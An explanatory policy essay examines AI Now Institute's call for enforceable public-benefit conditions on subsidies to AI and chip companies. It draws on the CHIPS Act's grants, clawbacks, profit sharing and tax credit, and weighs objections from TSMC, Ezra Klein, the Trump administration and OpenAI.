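# AI Now's call for binding public-interest conditions on AI subsidies

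## How public money can carry conditions: the CHIPS Act example

The AI Now Institute is a US policy research group that studies the AI industry and its concentration of power. Its work covers labor, privacy, competition, climate and AI industrial policy, meaning the spending, investment and regulation governments use to try to build up an AI sector. AI Now demands that governments stop giving AI and chip companies money, tax relief, land or electricity unless the companies accept enforceable obligations to the public.

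A condition is an obligation that a company accepts in return for public support (AI Now also uses the word "conditionality"). The main American precedent is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 (CHIPS Act), which funds domestic chip manufacturing and research. Its grants came with many conditions, some strict and some little more than encouragement.

### The forms of public support

A subsidy here means any public support that lowers a company's costs or risks. Chip factories and data centers receive subsidies in several forms. The federal figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

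- A grant is money that the company keeps. Congress appropriated $39 billion for CHIPS manufacturing incentives, and by January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 projects.
- An investment tax credit cuts a company's tax bill by a fixed share of what it invests. The CHIPS Act's credit now stands at 35 percent.
- With a loan, the government lends the money itself; with a guarantee, it promises to cover a private lender's losses. Two of the 19 companies also received CHIPS loans, worth $5.5 billion together.
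- An equity stake gives the government shares in return for its money. In August 2025 it agreed to release $8.9 billion to Intel for 9.9 percent of the company.
- A sales-tax exemption spares a data center the state tax on the servers and other equipment it buys.
- Land and power can come as a cheap site, a discounted electricity rate or a grid connection at public expense. Faster permits belong here too, since delay costs money. Chen (2026), in *The Big AI State*, describes how the Trump administration ordered agencies to weaken environmental protections and permitting requirements to get data centers built.

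A company can receive more than one of these forms of subsidy. It qualifies for a CHIPS grant only if a state or local government has already offered it an incentive. These state incentives can be large. New York committed $5.5 billion to secure a chip factory from the memory maker Micron, according to a March 2024 essay from the AI Now Institute.

### What makes a condition binding

A binding condition is written into a law or a contract and backed by monitoring and a penalty for breach. In a grant program, it usually develops in stages. Congress first passes a statute that authorizes the money and sets some obligations. An agency then publishes a funding notice, which lists what applicants must offer to win a grant. Finally, the company signs an award contract, and it owes nothing until then. The CHIPS program added a step before the contract, a nonbinding "preliminary memorandum of terms".

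Who can remove a condition depends on the stage at which it was added. Only Congress can repeal a statutory obligation, although it may let the agency waive one. A requirement that exists only in a funding notice is weaker. *CHIPS Incentives Program* (2023), the CHIPS notice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reserved the Commerce Department's right to amend it at any time. NIST is the part of Commerce that runs the program. Once a term is in a contract, the agency and the company can still renegotiate it.

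The construction deadline for CHIPS projects is a complete example of a condition on public money. The U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives* section requires the Secretary of Commerce to set target dates for starting and finishing each project by the time of the award. Recipients must generally report at least twice a year, and Commerce pays out the grant as the project reaches agreed milestones. If a company misses a target date, the Secretary must recover a growing share of the award, up to all of it, which is known as a clawback. The Secretary may waive the clawback after formally finding that the company could neither foresee nor control the cause of the delay, and must notify Congress within 15 days.

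Clawback is drastic and probably not the most useful remedy. Recovering money from a half-built factory is hard and may end the project the grant was meant to support. Withholding the next payment is easier. The notice also lists lesser steps, including refusing to cover particular costs, suspending the award and starting proceedings to bar the company from federal funding.

Enforcement rests almost entirely with the government. The notice gives third parties no rights, so a worker or a neighboring town cannot sue under it. The statute also keeps most of what companies disclose to Commerce confidential, even from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders who suspect a breach would often lack the records to show it.

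### What Congress wrote

Congress required prevailing wages on every construction project that receives CHIPS assistance. Under a federal wage law called Davis-Bacon, builders must pay laborers and mechanics at least the rate the Secretary of Labor finds standard for similar work in the area. The requirement does not cover the technicians who later run the factories.

To qualify for a grant, an applicant must also have made "commitments to worker and community investment", including training that the company pays for and programs that expand job opportunities for economically disadvantaged people. It also needs commitments from local colleges or training bodies. The statute sets no minimum amount for these commitments. Commerce must assign staff to see that companies carry out their commitments to disadvantaged people, and its Inspector General must audit the worker and community commitments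 within four years of the program's first payment. But Congress attached no automatic clawback to them, so the penalty for breaking one depends on the terms Commerce negotiated in the award contract.

The limit on expansion in China is far tighter. For ten years after the award, a recipient and its corporate affiliates may not make a significant deal that materially expands chip manufacturing in China or another "foreign country of concern". The ban exempts existing factories that make older chips (for logic chips, the 28-nanometer generation or older) and new capacity for such chips if it mainly serves the local market. A company that plans an expansion must notify Commerce, which has 90 days to decide whether the deal would breach the agreement. If it would, the company has 45 days to prove that it has dropped the plan. If it doesn't, the Secretary must recover the full grant unless the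 company agrees to measures that reduce the security risk.

A separate clawback, also for the full amount, applies if a recipient knowingly does joint research or technology licensing with a "foreign entity of concern" on technology that Commerce has flagged as raising security issues. The Commerce Department's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) set detailed rules for both limits and required each recipient to sign a binding agreement.

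Share buybacks, in which a company buys its own stock and so tends to raise the price, are a less clear case. The grant section of the statute doesn't mention them. It limits award money to four uses: building and equipping a facility, developing its workforce, preparing its site, and reasonable operating costs. A company therefore cannot spend the grant itself on buybacks, but this kind of restriction does little to stop it from spending other money on them, including money the grant has freed up.

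### What the Commerce Department added

The funding notice of February 28, 2023 went further than the statute, mostly for large awards. Any applicant requesting more than $150 million in direct funding (grants and similar payments, as opposed to loans) had to submit a plan for childcare for both factory and construction workers. The plan could use a center on or near the site, subsidies, or an agreement with existing providers. AI Now's 2024 essay describes a requirement that recipients guarantee affordable, high-quality childcare. The notice is a little weaker, because it requires a plan, which Commerce then judges on its quality, and only strongly encourages smaller applicants to provide one.

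Commerce, using the statute's language, justified the childcare rule as a way to expand job opportunities for disadvantaged people, including women. That language was broad enough that the agency could base a specific condition on it, but a later administration could also read it more narrowly.

Under the notice, applicants could choose to pledge not to buy back stock for five years, and Commerce would count the strength of that commitment in their favor. Commerce strongly encouraged union agreements on construction sites but did not require them, though applicants that declined had to submit extra plans showing how they would avoid delays. Companies also had to file a climate and environmental plan, but Commerce only recommended the goal of running new factories on 100 percent renewable energy.

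The most unusual addition was profit sharing, which the notice calls "upside sharing". Recipients of more than $150 million in direct funding must return part of any cash flows or returns that exceed their own projections by more than a threshold set in the award. The notice caps this repayment at 75 percent of the direct funding, and Commerce may waive the requirement in exceptional circumstances. The returned money goes toward the purposes of the CHIPS Act.

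### A worked example of profit sharing

Suppose a company builds a $10 billion factory with a $1 billion grant. That is 10 percent of the cost, inside the 5 to 15 percent that Commerce expected for most awards, and below the $3 billion of federal investment that a single project may receive without special certification to Congress. The company projects $20 billion in cash flow over the factory's life. The two sides agree on a threshold of $24 billion and a government share of 25 percent of anything above it. The payment is then the smaller of two amounts:

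25% × (actual cash flow − $24 billion), or 75% × $1 billion = $750 million.

| Actual lifetime cash flow | Excess over threshold | 25 percent share | Payment to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22 billion | none | none | none |
| $25 billion | $1 billion | $250 million | $250 million |
| $30 billion | $6 billion | $1.5 billion | $750 million (capped) |

The factory's cost, the grant, the cash flows, the threshold and the 25 percent share are all invented. The 75 percent cap is real.

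In the first row, the company beats its forecast by $2 billion and pays nothing because it has not reached the threshold. It reaches the cap at $27 billion and keeps every extra dollar above that. The company keeps at least $250 million of the grant however well the factory does. An equity stake has no limit on its value, but it can also become worthless.

Profit sharing also gives applicants some reason to forecast honestly, though how much depends on the share and the cap. Commerce relied on the company's projections to decide how large the grant should be, so an applicant had a reason to understate its prospects. If the profit-sharing threshold is based on the same projections, a low forecast brings a larger grant but also a lower threshold, so the company pays more later if the factory does well.

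### The tax credit has far fewer conditions

The CHIPS Act's other large subsidy is a tax credit with different terms. A company that builds a qualifying chip or chip-equipment factory receives a credit worth 35 percent of its qualified investment, provided construction begins by the end of 2026. In July 2025, Congress raised the rate from 25 to 35 percent for property that enters service after the end of that year.

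For many companies the credit is worth much more than the grant. If the whole cost of the hypothetical $10 billion factory qualified, the credit would be $3.5 billion, compared with a grant of $1 billion. The 2025 increase in the credit accounts for $1 billion of that, as much as the entire grant. Congress attached no new conditions to the increase, and the U.S. Code's amendment notes list only the change in percentage.

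The credit carries security limits similar to those on the grants. The chipmakers' trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, acknowledged in its *Comments to CPO on Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) that Congress had put guardrails against expansion in China on both. Orrick's *CHIPS Act* (2022), a law firm's guide to the legislation, describes the two sets of limits as "generally similar, but not identical" and notes that foreign entities of concern can receive neither subsidy. But the credit lacks the social conditions, so a company can claim it without paying prevailing wages, planning childcare, investing in the community or sharing its profits.

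The government can attach conditions to grants more easily than to tax credits, largely because grants are discretionary. The Commerce Department negotiates each award and can turn an applicant down, so it has leverage to ask for conditions. Any company that meets the legal definition is entitled to a tax credit, and the tax authority has no occasion to ask for more. If Congress wants conditions on a credit, it has to write them into the tax code. The tax credit also weakens the conditions on grants, because a chipmaker that finds them too onerous can decline the grant and still take the credit, which is the larger subsidy.

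### What the conditions left out

Even at their strictest, the CHIPS conditions govern how companies build factories, whom they train and where else they expand, but place few limits on what happens to the chips. No statutory condition caps prices or imposes a nondiscrimination obligation, which is a duty to serve all customers on equal terms without favoring one's own products or partners. Applicants had to tell Commerce which customers, or kinds of customers, they planned to supply, but they did not have to supply anyone in particular.

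Two parts of the notice come closest to addressing access. Commerce generally favored factories that could make logic chips for a range of customers. It also suggested that manufacturers reserve some capacity, at or below market rates, for "shuttle runs", which are shared production batches that small businesses and universities can use to try out designs. This reserved capacity would help someone test a new chip, but not a startup or laboratory that needs thousands of finished AI chips and cannot get them at an affordable price.

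The CHIPS program could not address market concentration, which AI Now regards as the central problem with compute (the computing power behind AI models, and the chips and data centers that supply it). The 19 companies with final awards make chips, or the materials and equipment used to make them. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, is not among them, and neither are Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which rent out computing power through their cloud services, so the program's conditions do not bind these companies. A duty to give rivals and researchers fair access would have to come through regulation, or through conditions on support that the cloud companies receive themselves, such as tax exemptions, land and power for their data centers.

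## AI Now's case for conditions

AI Now's argument begins with Nvidia and the large cloud companies, which the CHIPS conditions do not cover. A few firms control compute, so public money for AI tends to flow back to them. More AI is not in itself a public benefit. AI Now therefore argues that governments should decide whether to pay at all before deciding what the public gets in return.

AI Now built this case over several texts between 2021 and 2026, and its demands became stricter. The idea of conditions predates this work, and AI Now cites Amy Kapczynski and Joel Michaels on democratic industrial policy and Isabel Estevez on conditionalities. On data-center tax breaks, it relies heavily on Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate subsidies.

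### Why public money flows back to a few firms

In *Computational Power and AI* (September 2023), Vipra and Myers West traced the supply chain for compute and found several points where one firm or a handful had control. These firms include Nvidia; Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes Nvidia's chips; and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A startup that wants to build a model must get computing credits or another contract from one of these cloud companies. It can instead pay a firm such as OpenAI to use a hosted model, but OpenAI had its own partnership with Microsoft. Building a data center costs too much for almost any newcomer, and the chips and the engineers who know how to run them are scarce.

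This arrangement tends to last. Vipra and Myers West borrow researcher Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware, whatever its other merits. Very large models suit the hardware that the cloud companies have already paid for, so these companies have a strong reason to keep research focused on such models. A government that funds AI research without asking what kind will probably fund a lot of work that needs these companies' data centers.

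By 2026 the sums were far larger. In *AI and the American Dream*, written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, AI Now's co-executive director Myers West (2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion that year. OpenAI had signed deals worth $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon and $22 billion with CoreWeave. The deals with Oracle and CoreWeave somewhat weaken the claim that three cloud companies control access, but these newer suppliers also need advanced chips, and Nvidia still dominates chip design.

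The next step, that more AI is not itself a public benefit, is more contentious. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) object that the case for large-scale AI rests on growth forecasts with unfounded assumptions, while communities near data centers can already document the harm. The AI Now Institute went further in its 2026 recommendations to Congress, citing "the absence of clear public benefit from the AI boom". That general claim is hard to defend, and the argument doesn't depend on it. Even if AI brings large benefits, a subsidy benefits the public only if the company would not have made the investment anyway. When four companies plan to spend $700 billion in a year, it is fair to ask the subsidy's supporters to show that it affects investment.

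### The National AI Research Resource

The AI Now Institute's main example is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US program that gives researchers access to compute and data. In the final chapter of *Artificial Power*, AI Now traces the idea to a 2021 report from the National Security Commission on AI. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and its members included many other technology executives. Even so, it warned that consolidation in the AI industry threatened American competitiveness, and it proposed public computing and data resources to bring in more researchers and businesses.

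The original proposal relied on cloud contracts for its computing, with a rotating group of licensed providers on six-year terms. In October 2021, AI Now and the research institute Data & Society objected, calling the proposal "a tacit endorsement of a massive investment in large tech companies". A program that began as a response to concentration would pay the dominant firms to expand their own infrastructure. The planned contracts eventually came to $2.25 billion, with a cap of $200 million per provider.

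The cap partly addresses the objection. If it covered everything a provider could earn from the program, Amazon, Microsoft and Google could together have received at most $600 million, a little over a quarter of the total. However, money paid to other providers can still reach these three companies, because some of those providers rent space from them.

The National Science Foundation launched a pilot in January 2024 that combined government supercomputers with company donations. Amazon supported cloud credits for at least 20 research projects. Nvidia offered $24 million of computing on its DGX Cloud service, which runs at least partly in data centers belonging to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. OpenAI pledged $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts. The complaint about public money is much weaker here because the companies were donating. The complaint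 about dependence still applies, because donors choose how much to give and for what, and researchers get used to working on commercial platforms.

AI Now concedes that the pilot provided public value by matching more than 300 researchers with resources they might not otherwise have had. But it says the program could instead have funded research that does not depend on ever-larger models, data projects accountable to the communities they serve, and neglected technology outside AI, such as secure communications. It sees a similar choice in two state projects: CalCompute, a plan for a publicly owned computing cluster at the University of California, and Empire AI, which pools more than $400 million in public and private money for seven New York research institutions. Public ownership would remove cloud companies as intermediaries, although a public cluster would still have to buy its chips,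 most likely from Nvidia.

### How the demand grew

In 2023, Vipra and Myers West warned that subsidies could worsen concentration, but they did not list conditions for subsidies. They recommended antitrust enforcement, separation of business lines, nondiscrimination obligations, a ban on noncompete agreements and limits on companies' use of data. The noncompete ban follows from their account of scarcity, in which much of the knowledge needed for AI hardware is tacit, so rivals gain if experienced engineers can change jobs.

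AI Now addressed conditions in its March 2024 essay on US industrial policy, which examines the labor terms of the CHIPS Act. In an October 2024 report on Europe, it argued more generally that public funding, land, water and energy "must be attached to conditions". The inclusion of land, water and energy matters for data centers, which may need a site and a grid connection more than a grant.

The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (June 2025) ends with three suggested conditions for public AI funding. First, investment should neither depend on private industry nor lead to private capture, and private funders should not constrain the research. OpenAI's credits for NAIRR, which came with a list of topics, would probably fail this condition. Second, governments should steer the money away from defense and military expansion. Third, the conditions should counter corporate interests, advance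 climate goals and support unionized workers, marginalized communities and Indigenous land. The institute writes that governments "may include" these conditions and sets no threshold, deadline or penalty for any of them, so someone else would have to turn these principles into binding conditions.

The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) sets out the conditions in detail. The first draft, from December 2025, covered state and local policy, and more than 40 organizations endorsed that part. AI Now later added federal recommendations, which those organizations did not formally review or endorse. The fullest list is in the federal part, under the heading "Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI."

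### What the public would get

AI Now's most specific proposal on access concerns federal land. In *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*, it asks Congress to make every data center there publicly owned. Public research institutions would run them for AI research outside the "bigger is better" approach, and for other science that needs heavy computing. Researchers could not use them for weapons, fossil-fuel extraction, predictive policing or immigration enforcement, among other purposes. AI Now wants the government to impose these restrictions, although it objects when private donors restrict research.

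The list for subsidized private data centers has no equivalent requirement that cloud companies reserve capacity for universities or small firms. This gap is surprising because the argument starts from who controls compute.

The list also doesn't address the price of compute. *Artificial Power* comes closest, with a rule that would bar cloud providers from giving some customers better rates than others in a similar position. That would make prices equal but wouldn't make them low.

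AI Now is much more precise about electricity. A utility that builds power plants and lines for a data center may recover the cost from all its customers. In 2025 the AI Now Institute asked states to investigate whether households were subsidizing data centers in this way and, if so, to prohibit it. It also wanted a separate rate class for very large users, a discount plan for communities facing higher energy costs, and long contracts with minimum payments. These payments protect other customers if a data center leaves early. Suppose a utility spends $600 million on equipment for one data center and plans to recover the money evenly over 20 years. If the data center closes after five years, $450 million would still be unpaid, before interest, and other customers may have to cover it.

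By 2026 AI Now had a simpler demand, that data centers pay 100 percent of the cost of serving them, including transmission, generation, capacity and financing. Congress has since moved toward this with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would direct federal regulators to make large data centers cover their electricity costs and the grid upgrades they need (Edwards 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The Senate passed the act 62–33 in November 2026, and Blum reported on December 1 that Congress had approved it (Blum 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*). The payment requirement is a general rule, so a company cannot avoid it by turning down a subsidy. But the act also cuts red tape for power and infrastructure projects, and AI Now counts faster permits among the forms of assistance that should carry conditions.

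AI Now's competition proposals are detailed but mostly separate from its subsidy conditions. Brennan and colleagues would keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They would make Big Tech firms divest their cloud businesses, and would bar chip designers from investing in AI developers. They would also prohibit cloud providers from favoring their own products, using customers' data to build competing ones, or penalizing customers who compete with them. The 2026 toolkit repeats much of this as competition policy but does not include it in its list of subsidy conditions.

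Few companies would break themselves up to win a tax break, which is a good reason to keep structural separation out of a subsidy deal. A nondiscrimination obligation requires much less of them, so a government could plausibly attach one to a large tax exemption.

The labor conditions go well beyond those in the CHIPS Act. Data-center operators would hire full-time staff locally and directly, not through subcontractors. They would stay neutral while workers organize, pay at least a living wage that rises with inflation, and cover at least half of each worker's health-insurance premium. The AI Now Institute's *Economic Development* recommendations would also let local governments demand job standards in return for tax breaks, where state law allows. AI Now doesn't expect much from these conditions, because data centers create few permanent jobs, and writes that labor requirements "could offset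 some harm".

The list is strongest on accountability. Every form of assistance, from loans to faster permits, would carry an automatic clawback proportional to the breach. Agencies would check job claims against unemployment-insurance wage records and electricity costs against audited utility bills, rather than take a company's word for them. Repeat offenders would lose the support, repay it with interest and become ineligible for more. Subsidy caps and penalties would apply to the parent company and all its affiliates together, so a firm could not evade them by moving a project into a shell company. Residents would gain access to far more information, but enforcement would still rest with federal agencies.

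AI Now based several of these terms on weaknesses it saw in the CHIPS program, where it found that many conditions were not legally binding and some disappeared during implementation.

| Subject | CHIPS grants | AI Now's 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare | Applicants for large awards submit a plan | Operators provide it to all workers |
| Union agreements for construction | Commerce encourages them | Local governments should demand them |
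| Share buybacks | Companies cannot use grant money, and may pledge to stop for five years | A ban that covers all company funds, for a period left open |
| State and local incentives | A company needs one to qualify | A company may not take local or state tax abatements |
| Evidence of compliance | Company reports, mostly confidential | Independent records and a public database |

Conditions like the buyback ban can be hard to make effective. AI Now's example is the defense company BAE Systems, which received one of the first CHIPS awards, worth $35 million. The company had bought back roughly $3 billion of its shares in 2021 and 2022 and authorized another $1.9 billion in 2023. AI Now concludes that merely preferring companies that forgo buybacks is too weak. But a company like BAE would probably rather give up $35 million than cancel a buyback program of that size. The ban would keep public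 money from such companies but might not change their behavior.

### Conditions or refusal

In *Artificial Power*, AI Now argues that "rejecting the current paradigm of large-scale AI is necessary" to counter the industry's power. Bargaining over subsidy terms is hard to reconcile with that view, because better terms for building large-scale AI would do little if large-scale AI is itself the problem.

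In 2025 AI Now aimed its conditions mainly at public AI, meaning projects like NAIRR that might develop something different. For commercial data centers, it already recommended stopping or slowing construction until protections were in place, and repealing state tax exemptions. As fallbacks, states could cap the subsidy per permanent job, or limit the exemption to operators that buy renewable energy and invest in efficiency.

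The case for refusal became more explicit in November 2025. The AI Now Institute's *You may already be bailing out the AI business* introduced an op-ed arguing that regulatory changes and public funds were already protecting AI companies from a future downturn. That month, OpenAI's finance chief called for a federal backstop for AI investment.

The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, from the 2026 toolkit, defines a bailout as support that prevents a company or industry from collapsing. Several of its examples don't fit that definition. The government backed a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to power Microsoft's data centers, but Microsoft was not about to collapse. Wider government use of AI and help with exports look like ordinary industrial promotion. Myers West was more careful when she told the Senate in June 2026 that a bailout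 was "arguably already underway". The word matters because a government can bargain over an ordinary subsidy, but AI Now wants it to refuse a bailout outright.

The toolkit's stated purpose is "stopping, slowing, and restricting" data-center development, with lesser protections where that is not feasible. AI Now wants Congress to repeal tax breaks such as the rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of data-center equipment immediately. The AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* would also disqualify data centers from state and local development incentives. AI Now would bar private data centers from federal land; the public-ownership rule is a fallback if Congress will not agree.

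The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* also calls for a time-limited national halt to approvals and construction, so that states and localities can pass protections first. AI Now wants a national measure because developers can avoid local rules by moving. After opposition in Memphis, one project moved across the state line, where it still affected the same people's air and water.

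The AI Now Institute's first priority is for Congress to repeal existing subsidies. It also asks for conditions on future investment, but says these must not become a justification for new funding. Repeal may fail, so it makes sense to propose terms for whatever subsidies survive. But some of the terms are so demanding that they would effectively rule out subsidies. A subsidized data center could not run on oil, gas or nuclear power, and would need additional renewable supply at every hour of the day, without diesel generators as a backup. No executive at any company that builds, finances or operates it could receive more than $5 million until comprehensive regulation was in place. Few large companies would accept these terms, and AI Now acknowledges that its rules on water, energy and air can also serve to restrict development.

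If companies decline the subsidy, taxpayers save money, but workers and neighbors lose the protections attached to it. A moratorium avoids this problem because a developer cannot build without permission. It works like a condition, except that the government withholds permission instead of money until the protections exist.

In her June 2026 testimony, Myers West asked Congress to investigate federal support for AI companies and to stop the bailout. She proposed no conditions under which the support could continue.

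## The case for few or no conditions

Few opponents of conditions were responding to AI Now. The chipmakers, builders and columnists who complained in 2023 were reacting to the CHIPS funding notice, and in 2025 the White House and OpenAI were arguing for faster AI construction. Their arguments still apply to AI Now's proposal, often more strongly, because its 2026 list of conditions is longer and stricter than anything in the CHIPS program.

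### Costs that may drive investors away

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) was the most prominent objector. It was spending $40 billion on two Arizona factories and wanted up to $15 billion in federal support, about half of it in tax credits. Its chairman, Mark Liu, told an industry meeting in March 2023 that "some of the conditions are unacceptable" (Gordon, 2023, *TSMC wants $15 billion in government aid for its U.S. chips plant*). He also warned that the rules could deter potential partners from applying (Focus Taiwan, 2023, *Certain restrictions in U.S. CHIPS Act are 'unacceptable'*).

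TSMC worried most about profit sharing. It feared that the factories might not be worth building if the government capped their profit, and that a global supply chain would make the profit hard to calculate. The first fear was misplaced, since the notice capped only the repayment. The second has more merit. The AI Now Institute's own 2024 essay notes that chips from the Arizona plant would go back to Taiwan for packaging. Someone would then have to decide how much of a finished chip's price to credit to the Arizona factory, and TSMC would gain from a low figure.

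TSMC also objected to revealing unit prices and production capacity, according to FTV News' *TSMC grapples with securing US funding while guarding trade secrets* (2023). The Commerce Department replied that it would keep business information confidential and take a share only if cash flow exceeded projections, as ETCentric's *TSMC Seeks $15 Billion in U.S. Incentives to Build Foundries* reported. Confidentiality is a reasonable answer to a company worried about its rivals, but it also stops the public from checking whether the company keeps its promises. AI Now wants a public database. Job counts and electricity bills reveal much less than unit prices, so a disclosure rule limited to figures like these could probably satisfy both sides.

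Samsung and SK Hynix, which make chips in China, were more concerned about the limits on expansion there. South Korea's trade ministry complained that the CHIPS conditions would "make the United States less attractive as an investment option". This objection barely weakens AI Now's case, because the China limits serve national security and most critics of the social conditions would keep them.

Two American builders' groups objected to the labor terms. The notice encouraged, but did not require, project labor agreements, which are union agreements covering a construction site. AGC, a contractors' association, told Commerce in March 2023 that it opposed any government preference for them. Associated Builders and Contractors called them inflationary and pointed out that Congress had not mentioned them in the CHIPS Act.

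AI Now's 2024 essay wrongly describes TSMC's "CEO Morris Chang" as a vocal opponent of "unionization mandates" tied to federal funding. Chang, the company's founder, had retired in June 2018, according to TSMC's annual report for that year, and C.C. Wei was chief executive when the essay appeared. The CHIPS rules contained no unionization mandate. The essay also cites a podcast from April 2022, four months before the CHIPS Act became law, so Chang could not have been discussing its terms. Chang actually complained that the United States lacks manufacturing talent. An Arizona pipe trades union disputed that, alleging that TSMC's side had invented a shortage to bring in cheaper workers from abroad.

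Supporters of conditions can reply that companies applied despite them. Commerce received about 600 statements of interest and requests for $70 billion, nearly double the money available, according to Washington Monthly's *In Defense of Everything Bagel Liberalism* (2025). TSMC took a grant, and in March 2025 it announced plans to more than double its Arizona investment.

The rush of applicants shows that the whole package was attractive, but it is weak evidence about projects that were barely worth building in the United States. Suppose the hypothetical $10 billion factory, with its $1 billion grant and $3.5 billion tax credit, would cost $4.45 billion more to build and run than the same factory in Taiwan. The subsidies cover the gap with $50 million to spare. The company would still build in the United States if the conditions cost it $40 million, but if they cost $100 million it would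 choose Taiwan unless Commerce added another $50 million to the grant. Most projects are probably not this close, but an agency cannot easily tell which ones are. When a project is this close, the government is in effect buying childcare or higher wages through the grant, and it should ask whether it could buy them more cheaply elsewhere.

### One program with many goals

A long list of goals can weaken a program even if each goal adds only a small burden. Klein (2023) made this argument about the CHIPS notice in *The Problem With Everything-Bagel Liberalism*, a month after the notice came out. Klein compared such a program to a bagel with so many toppings that it is no longer good.

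The essay begins with Tahanan, a building of 145 studio apartments for homeless people in San Francisco. It was built in three years for less than $400,000 a unit, while similar projects often take six years or more and cost $600,000 to $700,000 a unit. A $50 million private grant let the developers avoid the rules that come with public money, such as one that steers work to contractors with average revenue below $7 million a year. The developers estimated that requirements like this could add six to nine months and millions of dollars. But Tahanan also used factory-built units, and a state law sped up its approval, so the rules on public money explain only part of the difference.

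Klein saw the same habit in the CHIPS notice, which included requests for childcare, diverse suppliers, climate plans and investment in transit and housing, but did little to lower the cost of building. Klein worried about the accumulation of requirements and did not expect childcare to make the program fail: "These are expensive factories that can figure out child care." Adam Ozimek, an economist quoted in the essay, added that a high-cost highway still gets built if the government spends more, but an attempt to create a globally competitive industry can fail.

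Writers further to the right took up the argument. Bourne (2023), of the libertarian Cato Institute, wrote in the National Review article *National Conservatives Can't Wish Away Political Realities* that CHIPS funding was "buckling under progressive wish-list items". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Making the Perfect the Enemy of the Good* blamed the habit of adding such items for making projects slower and more expensive. Klein returned to the theme in *Abundance*, his March 2025 book with Derek Thompson.

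Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told Klein that the supposed requirements were "nudges" and served the main goal. She said that a new chip factory needs 7,000 to 9,000 workers and that unemployment in the building trades was close to zero, so companies had to recruit women and so think about childcare. This argument works well for childcare and training but less well for supplier diversity, and Klein was right to press her on it.

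Washington Monthly extends Raimondo's defense, arguing that many of the conditions were ordinary due diligence. A shortage of skilled workers had helped delay TSMC's first Arizona factory. Micron was already building a daycare center across from its Idaho headquarters, and it chose a site in New York over one in Texas partly for the water supply.

A condition the company would have met anyway doesn't change its behavior, which weakens this defense. AI Now makes the same complaint about subsidies for investments that would have happened regardless. Such a condition is still worth having as insurance against a careless recipient, but it can't also count as a large public gain. Conditions that do change a company's behavior are likely to cost it money.

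Another argument for conditions is that they help subsidies win public consent. In 2018, after secret negotiations, New York offered Amazon $3 billion in incentives for a new headquarters. Residents and politicians protested, and Amazon withdrew in February 2019. When New York created a $10 billion fund for chipmakers in 2022, it required job creation, lower emissions, training for low-income residents and prevailing wages. Micron announced a $100 billion investment that October. The contrast is suggestive, but Micron also expected federal money, and Amazon had promised New York a school and some job training. Virginia kept its share of the Amazon project.

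Washington Monthly concedes that "a tangle of attached strings risks strangling a project". The dispute over CHIPS is therefore about how many conditions to attach and which ones. Klein warns that conditions may prevent a factory from being built, and assumes that everyone wants it. AI Now, however, wants fewer data centers, so it would not consider a list of conditions a failure for discouraging construction. Someone who wants the data centers built on better terms should take Klein's warning seriously and choose a much shorter list.

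### Speed and competition with China

In July 2025, the Trump administration argued for fewer conditions on the grounds of speed. Its *America's AI Action Plan* describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and warns that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. The plan directs the CHIPS office to focus on a strong return for taxpayers and to remove "all extraneous policy requirements" from the projects it funds. A White House official told CBS News that the diversity rules "slow down the delivery of critical projects" and that the plan would also remove the climate requirements.

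The administration does not object to all conditions. Under the same plan, the American computing stack is to be built on American products and kept free of technology from foreign adversaries. The administration also wants a return on public money, and a month after the plan came out the government agreed to take its stake in Intel. But its view of what the public should get does not include childcare or emissions.

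Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, supported the energy argument in October 2025 by telling the White House science office that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. Lehane called the difference an "electron gap" and proposed a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year, with faster permits, quicker grid connections and shorter environmental reviews on federal land.

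If power is the bottleneck, conditions matter to the extent that they delay construction. AI Now's demand for additional renewable supply at every hour of the day, with no diesel backup, could delay a data center for years, and a moratorium would stop it altogether. Other conditions, such as profit sharing, clawbacks, wage reporting and a nondiscrimination obligation, apply mostly after the building is finished, so they may make a project less profitable but need not delay it. The China argument is therefore a strong objection to the moratorium but a rather weak one to these later conditions.

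AI Now rejects the AI race as a reason for subsidies. In its *Did Sam Altman Accidentally Admit That the AI Bubble Is Here*, co-executive director Amba Kak said of the Action Plan that the government was "almost committing to underwrite this market no matter what". In June 2026, Myers West told the Senate that AI spending was pulling capital away from manufacturing and other productive sectors, and that a single large bet on AI could narrow future innovation. This is a good reply to the claim that more AI investment always strengthens the country, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks AI leadership has decisive military value, because that person would accept less investment elsewhere.

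Chen, writing for Data & Society, adds that data centers do not lack private capital. Government support instead makes investors more certain of their returns. Support that only makes a planned project safer for its owners does little to speed it up, so the government could ask for something in exchange without losing much ground to China.

### Benefits without conditions

AI companies can also argue that they already serve the public, so the government doesn't need to bargain for benefits. Lehane's letter makes this argument in unusual detail. An internal OpenAI analysis found that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5 percent to economic output over three years. OpenAI's building plans would need the equivalent of a fifth of the existing workforce in skilled trades such as electricians and mechanics. More than 800 million people used its products each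 week, most of them for free.

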